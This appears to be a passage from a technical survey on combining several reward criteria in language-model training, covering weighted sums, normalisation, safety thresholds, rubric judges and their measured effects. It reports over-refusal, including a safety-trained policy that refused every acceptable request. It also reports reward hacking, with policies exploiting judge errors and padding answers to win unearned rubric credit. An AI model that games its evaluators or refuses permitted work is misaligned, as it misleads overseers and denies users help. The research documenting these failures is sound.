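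According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of output, because every added label gives more information about the shared body. This result holds in the limit of unlimited data and for a body large enough to fit all the criteria at once. The criteria don't have to compete for capacity in a body that large, so the theorem doesn't rule out interference in models as small as those Tanwar and Atanasova trained.

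## Combining the scores into one reward

Developers who collect a separate label for each criterion must still decide how to trade the criteria off against each other when they choose the rule for combining the scores. Raters who give one overall label make this trade-off implicitly. Writing the rule down makes the trade-off visible, but the rule may not match anyone's judgement of whole answers.

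### Weighted sums

The simplest combination rule multiplies each criterion's score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

In a new pair of answers, answer A scores 2.0 on helpfulness and −1.0 on safety, while the more cautious answer B scores 0.5 and 1.0. With a weight of 0.5 on each criterion, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. If the helpfulness model's scores were three times as large, A would get 6.0 for helpfulness and B would get 1.5, so A would win by 2.5 to 1.25 with the same weights. Both versions of the helpfulness model rank every answer in the same order, but they lead to opposite choices.

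Bradley–Terry training doesn't put two criteria on a common scale. The gap between two responses' scores reflects how predictably people choose one over the other, not how much the difference matters. If raters agree more often about helpfulness than about safety, the helpfulness model will tend to produce wider gaps. Adding a margin to the loss also widens the gaps. Giving the two scores equal weights therefore doesn't make the criteria equally important.

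The exchange rate between criteria is often easier to think about than the weights. If answer A scores 1.5 points higher than answer B on helpfulness but 2 points lower on safety, A gets the higher combined reward whenever a point of safety is worth less than 0.75 points of helpfulness. A developer can look at real pairs near this threshold and judge which answer should win.

### Normalising the scores

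To remove arbitrary differences in scale, developers can subtract each criterion's mean score and divide by its standard deviation:

$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Tripling the helpfulness scores then changes nothing, because it also triples $\sigma_k$. But the unit now depends on which answers the developer uses to calculate the mean and standard deviation. If nearly all of them are safe, the standard deviation for safety is small, and slight differences in safety count heavily. A sample full of dangerous answers has the opposite effect.

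Some training algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), normalise rewards. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. With several criteria, developers usually add up the rewards first and normalise the total. As *Decomposer* (2026) points out, criteria with a high variance can then dominate, even if the developer gave the others substantial weight. For example, if helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3 within a group, safety scores have one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated and equally weighted, helpfulness accounts for 97% of the variance in the total.

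Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A = \sum_k w_k \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

It then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add criteria.

The order of normalising and summing matters even when all the rewards have the same range. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point on each of two criteria. The first answer earns nothing. If the second earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. Normalising the totals gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so training reinforces an answer that meets both criteria no more strongly than one that meets only one. GDPO normalises each reward before summing, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41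 in the second, before batch normalisation.

Liu and colleagues give another example with three answers, but it doesn't support their method. Two answers meet only the first criterion and one meets only the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but this is true only for each criterion separately. With equal weights, the advantages cancel exactly when added.

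Normalising within a group also discards the size of each gap. If A and B are the only answers in a group, each wins one criterion, so GDPO with equal weights gives them the same combined score. In a group of 16 where 15 answers meet a yes-or-no criterion, the one that fails gets −3.75 on that criterion, whether the fault is dangerous advice or a missing bracket. If all 16 answers are about equally safe, dividing by a tiny standard deviation can make random errors in the safety scores count as much as real differences in helpfulness.

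In experiments, GDPO brought modest gains. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, with 80.7% of answers in the correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and no answers had the correct format. For a model twice the size, GDPO's advantage over GRPO in accuracy fell from 2.6 to 1.7 percentage points. Other developers have since used GDPO, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

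### A safety threshold

Normalisation puts the scores on comparable scales, but a weighted sum still applies the same exchange rate everywhere. For Llama 2, Meta switched between its two reward models instead:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is flagged or } r_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scores in this formula lie between 0 and 1. Meta used only the safety score for prompts it had flagged because they might lead to unsafe answers, and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it used only the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the result back to an unbounded score and normalised it, partly to balance it against the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

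A developer using this rule has to choose the threshold and decide which prompts to flag. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it (recall). Raising the threshold would catch more unsafe answers and also more safe ones.

Answer A's safety score of −1.0 becomes 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is above the threshold, so the threshold misses it. Unless someone has flagged the prompt, the rule compares A and B on helpfulness alone, and A wins easily. If the prompt is flagged, B wins, and its low helpfulness does not count against it.

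The rule can give an answer below the safety threshold a higher reward than one above it. Suppose one answer to an unflagged prompt has a safety score of 0.14, while another is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05. The first receives a reward of 0.14 and the second 0.05, so training favours the unsafe answer. This happens because the rule treats scores from two different models as if they measured the same thing.

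### A constraint with an adaptive weight

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues treat safety as a limit to respect, and not as something to maximise. Their first formulation requires every answer to have a cost of zero or less, where cost is the harmfulness score from their cost model. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they limit the average cost instead:

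$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The limit relies on the zero point that the safe and unsafe marks gave the cost model. Training in effect maximises a weighted combination whose weight, the multiplier $\lambda$, changes along the way:

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda\,(\bar C + d)$$

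Here $\bar C$ is a running average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. When the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety gets more weight; when it is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls. For example, if $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, an average 2 points over the limit raises $\lambda$ to 1.08, and an average 2 points under lowers it to 0.92.

Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. They used GPT-4 to judge each resulting policy against the starting model. Training with weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and training with weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved the policy less than the multiplier did.

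In principle, a fixed weight could do just as well, because the multiplier should eventually settle at some value, and training with that value from the start has the same optimum. The adaptive method's practical advantage is that it searches for this value within a single run. The best fixed weight may lie between the ones that Dai and colleagues tried, and their experiment covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and two criteria.

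The adaptive method still needs tuning. Between the first and second rounds of training, Dai and colleagues tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3, halved the starting value of $\lambda$ and quadrupled its learning rate. In the third round, they returned the starting value to 1. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, but they also added new labels and adversarial prompts, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the multiplier.

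A policy can also meet a limit on the average cost while giving some seriously unsafe answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero, even though the tenth answer has a more than 99.9% chance of being unsafe under the cost model. Training may even favour unsafe answers when the multiplier $\lambda$ is low. If A has a cost of 1 and B a cost of −1, training favours A whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.75, and $\lambda$ can fall that low when the policy is safe on average.

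### Choosing the score by prompt type

A developer can avoid weighing criteria against each other by using only one of them on each prompt:

$$R(x,y) = r_{k(x)}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $k(x)$ is the criterion assigned to that prompt. DeepSeek used this rule for R1, which had separate sets of helpfulness and safety prompts. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, normalises rewards within each prompt's group of answers, so it never compares scores from the two reward models, whose scales may differ.

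The developer has to sort the prompts instead of setting weights, and the rule fails on prompts that need both criteria. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the prompt is in the safety set, a flat refusal can get as much reward as a clear warning. If it is in the helpfulness set, an answer that adds instructions for making a toxic gas isn't penalized for them.

### Learning the weights

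Developers can also fit the weights to data. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM with 19 outputs, trained on ratings from eight datasets. A small additional network, called a gating network, reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and produces a weight for each output:

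$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

If the network gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2 for a dangerous prompt, B scores 0.9 and A scores −0.4. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for a harmless prompt, A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.55. The weights depend only on the prompt, so a policy can't raise its reward by writing an answer that shifts them.

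Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and because the weights can't be negative, no weighting could cancel this. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, chosen so that the adjusted score $r'_k$ had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This correction depends on the reference data, as does the standard deviation used in normalisation.

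ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model whose backbone it uses. But the paper doesn't report a version with fixed weights, so the extra ratings and comparisons may account for some or all of the gain.

To train the gating network, the researchers froze the rest of the model and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to ten sets of comparisons, about a million pairs in total. Most of these pairs are labelled only with which answer is better. So even a system designed around separate criteria uses overall labels for calibration, and these reintroduce whatever biases the raters had, such as the preference for sycophantic answers that Williams found.

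Calibration can take far less data when there are only a few weights to fit. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI that adds a safety term to an ordinary helpfulness reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_{i} w_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a number between 0 and 1. Most are a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology or judges the user. Others give the probability that the answer belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal". Each type of request has about 20 of these features.

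OpenAI fitted the weights on answers that a language model had written to order. For a request that the policy should refuse, the set contained an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The company's written rules determined the ranking. For each pair in which answer $a$ should outrank answer $b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

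It reaches zero only when $a$ leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives 3 points to the answer with forbidden content and 1 to the ideal refusal, the safety term has to score the refusal at least 3 points higher. This solves the problem of scale, because the fit puts the safety weights in the same units as the helpfulness model's scores. If the developer retrains that model, the weights need fitting again, but this takes only a few minutes on a laptop.

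These rankings are also overall verdicts, but they come from a written policy rather than from raters. About 300 prompts for each type of request were enough to fit the weights well. People labelled only 518 answers, and OpenAI used those labels to improve the grading model's instructions.

Mu and colleagues compared the resulting policy with one whose reward model had learned from human safety labels and another trained only for helpfulness. Their own team judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

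| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance but not the safest policy. An earlier version of the policy trained on human labels had refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Only a third of the training examples for such requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model had hardly learned that refusing could be wrong. A rule in the reward itself penalises an unnecessary refusal as soon as the policy writes one.

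The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplied them by 10. Both versions generally refused more acceptable requests than the fitted weights did. The policy trained with the larger weights was about as safe as the one trained on human labels and made far fewer unnecessary refusals. Fitting is therefore not always necessary, but a developer who sets weights by hand has to tune their overall size as well as their proportions.

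Weights that fit the examples may still fail on answers unlike them. OpenAI checked the fit on held-out prompts, but the answers to those prompts came from the same process as the examples. During training, the policy can learn other ways to score well.

### Compensation and gates

All weighted sums allow compensation, in which a high score on one criterion makes up for failure on another. With equal weights, an answer that scores 7 on helpfulness and −5 on safety gets 1.0, which beats B's 0.75. Raising the weight on safety makes the penalty larger, but a high enough helpfulness score can still make up for it because a Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit. Compensation can also occur when a judge model awards points for the items on a rubric.

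Compensation is a particular problem when the less important criterion is also easier to meet. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In one run, the model learned to meet the length limit almost perfectly within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. When one criterion is much easier to meet than another, even a small reward for meeting it can be enough for the policy to optimise it first.

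A gate prevents this exchange by awarding points for the easy criterion only if the answer passes on the vital one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correctness reward stays in the sum, so the totals are as follows.

| Answer | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |
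| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

With the plain sum, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. The gate removes the reward for brevity when the answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested the gate with both ways of normalising. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
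|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy but also led to more overlong answers. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects with the gate. But a year's AIME contains only 30 problems, and on the other four benchmarks the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and 1.9 points.

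A gate also removes information. If the policy solves a problem only 5% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will be wrong 44% of the time. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, they will all be wrong 85% of the time. In those groups, every answer earns zero and the policy learns nothing about correctness or length. A graded reward for the vital criterion reduces this problem. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests that a program passed and gave points for length only if it passed them all, so a program that passed 90% of the tests still earned 0.9 points.

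When the gate depends on a reward model's score instead of a definite check, small errors near the threshold can have large effects. Two equally safe answers that score 0.14 and 0.16 for safety would fall on opposite sides of Meta's threshold. A gate also doesn't reward further improvement on a criterion once an answer has passed the threshold. Gates therefore work best on criteria that a developer can check reliably and that have a natural pass mark, such as whether a program runs.

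### Leaving the weights open

In the methods described so far, the developer sets one combination rule for all users. Users may reasonably want different balances between the criteria, especially on style, and some methods let them or the company deploying the model choose the balance.

In *Arithmetic Control*, Wang and colleagues put the weights into the prompt. A user might ask for a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity. An answer that scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity gets 20 points, while a shorter one that scores 60 and 40 gets 24. The researchers train the policy on many such weightings, using the highest-scoring answer for each.

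This gives a single model that covers a range of preferences, but it takes more sampling. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers for each of five weightings, a total of 80, whereas a fixed weighting would have needed 16. Each of the four rounds took about 60 GPU hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. When scored by the researchers' own reward model, the policy offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The two were about equal when judged by GPT-4. The experiment covered only helpfulness and verbosity, and adding criteria would give the policy many more combinations to learn.

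Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to several criteria and train a separate policy for each set of weights. With two criteria, the loss on a comparison for criterion 1 is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta_{\text{policy}} - w_2\,\Delta r_2}{w_1}\right)$$

$\Delta_{\text{policy}}$ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than of the other answer, relative to the starting model. $\Delta r_2$ is the preferred answer's lead on the second criterion according to an ordinary reward model, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from the starting model. At the optimum, $\beta\,\Delta_{\text{policy}}$ equals the weighted sum of the leads on both criteria. For A and B with equal weights, this sum is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25, so the policy should shift slightly towards B, even though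 A was preferred on helpfulness.

Zhou and colleagues' method took 4.0 GPU hours to train each policy for safety and helpfulness, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. For long answers to factual questions, it took 9.4 GPU hours, compared with 34.0. Total training time grows with the number of weightings, so the six they used for safety would take 24 GPU hours with their method and 83 with reinforcement learning. Their policies performed about as well as those from reinforcement learning or better, though only automatic judges assessed them.

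Another approach is to train one policy for each criterion and average their parameters, using the desired weights. Changing the weights then requires no further training. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) explains that the averaged policy may do badly on every criterion if the separate policies have moved far apart. The paper proposes merging the policies every few steps and continuing training from the result. Merging after every step is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the rewards, and merging only at the end is the same as the original approach. Frequent merging keeps the policies closer together, but each run then produces a policy for only one set of weights.

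Letting users adjust the weights works well for criteria such as length and complexity, where users can judge what they want and a poor choice does little harm. It works less well for safety, because a user who wants a dangerous answer could turn the weight down. A developer can combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed gate for safety and letting users adjust the other weights.

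## Using a judge model and written criteria instead of trained reward models

Developers can get the scores for a combination rule by writing the criteria down and prompting a judge model to mark each answer against them, instead of training reward models. Much of the later work builds on the procedure in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). First, a language model uses a reference answer to write a rubric for each training prompt. The policy then writes 16 answers to the prompt, a judge model marks them against the rubric, and GRPO makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. The paper's rubrics cover about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and have an average of 7.5 criteria each.

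One of the medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria: the answer must use the right formula, and it must recommend about 150 mEq. Three important criteria cover the working, the patient's data and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit at first. There is also one optional criterion and one pitfall, meaning a likely mistake that the answer should avoid. The judge gives each criterion $j$ a mark $c_j$ of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

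$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights $w_j$ at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The weights in this example add up to 5.3, so an answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, although the dose was what the user asked for.

### One mark per criterion or one for the whole rubric

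Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted sum explicit aggregation. They compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The developer controls the weights in explicit aggregation, whereas in implicit aggregation the judge combines the criteria in a way that nobody can inspect. However, the judge can then take into account that an answer without a dose is of little use.

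The single mark gave the best results overall, and the researchers say fixed weights may be brittle. They also compared different sources of rubrics, using single marks throughout. The scores below are from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
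| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge a reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The importance labels didn't measurably help. In a separate comparison, rubrics with labels scored 37.2% and rubrics without them scored 38.8%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

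These figures may overstate the method's benefit. HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Training with rubrics raised accuracy on that test by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with training on scores given without a rubric.

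### What the judge calls cost

A rubric reward needs few preference labels or none. People write rubrics or reference answers instead, and according to the HealthBench figures, a model given a good reference answer can write the rubric as well as people can. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) avoided human annotation by having a model write questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge sees the source passage when it marks an answer, but the policy does not.

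Developers create each rubric once, but the judge model runs at every training step. If the policy writes 8 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and each rubric has 10 criteria, marking every criterion separately takes 80,000 judgements, while marking each answer as a whole takes 8,000. The compute required also depends on how many judgements the developer requests in one call. The table is based on assumed lengths of 1,000 tokens for a prompt and answer together, 50 for each criterion and 20 for each verdict.

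| Marking method | Judgements | Judge calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per criterion | 80,000 | 80,000 | 85.6 million |
| One call that returns all ten marks | 80,000 | 8,000 | 13.6 million |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 8,000 | 8,000 | 12.2 million |

Batching the ten criteria into one call removes 84% of the tokens, because the judge reads the answer once instead of ten times. It saves less when answers are short, and would remove only 38% if the prompt and answer took up 50 tokens. It also saves little if the judge writes a long explanation for each verdict. Batching can also produce a halo effect, where the judge's verdict on one criterion influences its verdicts on the others.

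Bhattarai and colleagues score all of an answer's criteria in one judge call, but with 32 answers to each of 64 prompts, they still make 2,048 calls per training step. These calls take up most of the training time. In *V-Rubrics*, a project on questions about images, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 352,938 criteria for 50,248 examples, and a judge with 235 billion parameters scored each criterion independently. With eight answers per example, one pass through that dataset would require about 2.8 million judgements.

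### Judging half of the criteria

Many of the judge's verdicts on individual criteria don't affect training. If all the answers to a prompt meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and policy.

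Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats criteria like exam questions. Each has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The chance that an answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion is

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, given a prior that makes extreme values unlikely. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards.

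The same model shows which criteria are worth judging. With $\phi$ for the normal density, the Fisher information that a verdict carries about quality is

$$I_j(z) = \frac{a_j^2\,\phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}$$

With a discrimination of 1, a criterion carries 0.64 units of information if the answer has an even chance of meeting it, but only 0.12 if the chance is 2%, because the verdict is then nearly certain in advance. The method judges the criterion that carries the most information across the whole group of answers, updates its estimates of quality, and repeats.

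Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Scores are the average share of criteria that the trained policy met.

| Reward | Criteria judged | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | 73.4% |
| Weighted sum | Random half | 71.1% |
| Rubric Response Theory | All | 74.6% |
| Rubric Response Theory | Random half | 73.0% |
| Rubric Response Theory | Most informative half | Within 0.1 points of 73.4% |

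Judging half of the criteria matched an ordinary weighted sum with full judging, but lost the 1.2 points that the new method gains when all criteria are judged. Choosing the criteria carefully added only about 0.4 points over choosing them at random. On the two datasets where the researchers measured efficiency, judging half of the criteria cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24–29%.

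Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. With two other policies, the full method and the weighted sum finished within 0.2 points of each other. The method also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as one underlying quality rises. That is plausible for a list of facts that an answer should contain, but not for helpfulness and harmlessness on dangerous prompts, where answers that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

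### Which judging errors average out

Marking criteria separately can make the total less noisy. Suppose that the judge's error on each criterion has a variance of $\tau^2$, that the errors are independent and average zero, and that criterion $j$ has a share $\alpha_j$ of the total weight. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the reward is then

$$\tau^2 \sum_j \alpha_j^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}$$

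where $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. For ten equally weighted criteria it is 10, so a standard error of 0.2 on each mark becomes 0.06 on the total. If one criterion has half the weight and nine others share the rest, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is only 3.6, and the standard error is 0.11.

Errors that the criteria share don't average out. If the errors on any two of ten equally weighted criteria have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the total is 0.12, and adding more criteria can't reduce it below 0.11. For example, a judge that tends to credit confident answers will do so across many criteria. Such errors are harmful because they favour some answers over others. A judge that is equally lenient towards every answer does little damage, because GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt.

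Most errors by current judges seem to persist when the judge is asked again. When Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the same verdict three times, only 1.3% of its verdicts differed from the consensus. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 disagreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 7% of criteria. The two figures come from different models and datasets, and the panel can also be wrong, but the gap suggests that repeating or averaging verdicts corrects only a small share of errors.

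### Credit for missing content

Persistent errors do more harm in training than in evaluation, because the policy learns to write the answers that trigger them. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training the same policy against a weak judge and a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria before training. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy newly met according to its judge and counted how many the three-model panel unanimously rejected.

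| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent new successes were false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical prompts. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

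The strong judge made about one-seventh as many false awards, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the false awards, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. A second judge of a different make may therefore miss many of the same faults.

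Mahmoud and colleagues propose using a stronger judge and stopping training in time. To find the stopping point without the panel, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training.

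Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, directly tested whether credit depends on content. In one of their examples, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often follow-up visits should be and whether that depends on where people live. One criterion requires the answer to ask for the patient's location. The policy wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

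In one experiment, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, removing everything that satisfied it and leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the general statements and left the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content made both judges less likely to give credit, but usually didn't change the verdict. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of that content, the true rate of unearned credit is a little lower.

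In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give a credit of 0.1. They also adjust the rubric's wording and weights during training and add a reward for answers from which a small model can answer factual questions about the case.

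The full method raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 10.6 with ordinary GRPO to 13.0. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 on the same test without any of these changes to the reward. On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, the gains over ordinary GRPO ranged from 6 to 20 points across three policies. Each configuration had only one training run.

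### Higher scores and worse answers

A policy can also get worse even when the judge applies the rubric correctly, if the rubric doesn't penalise the faults in the policy's answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge, rubric-based judges preferred the trained policy, but judges without a rubric preferred the model it started from. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers attribute this to faults that the rubrics left out.

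*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the decline in answer quality after rubric training to adding up the scores for individual criteria. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

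An experiment on the untrained model's answers shows why. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any weighted sum lets gains on some criteria compensate for losses on others, and a long rubric gives the policy many easy ways to gain points.

The researchers then kept the criteria and changed how they counted.

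| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criterion marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The last row shows ProRubric, the paper's remedy. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, and rewrites each group as one requirement. It also adds a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness, though the policy still scored 17 points below the untrained model. Summing across groups still rewards extra material, and the answers remained about three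 times as long as before training.

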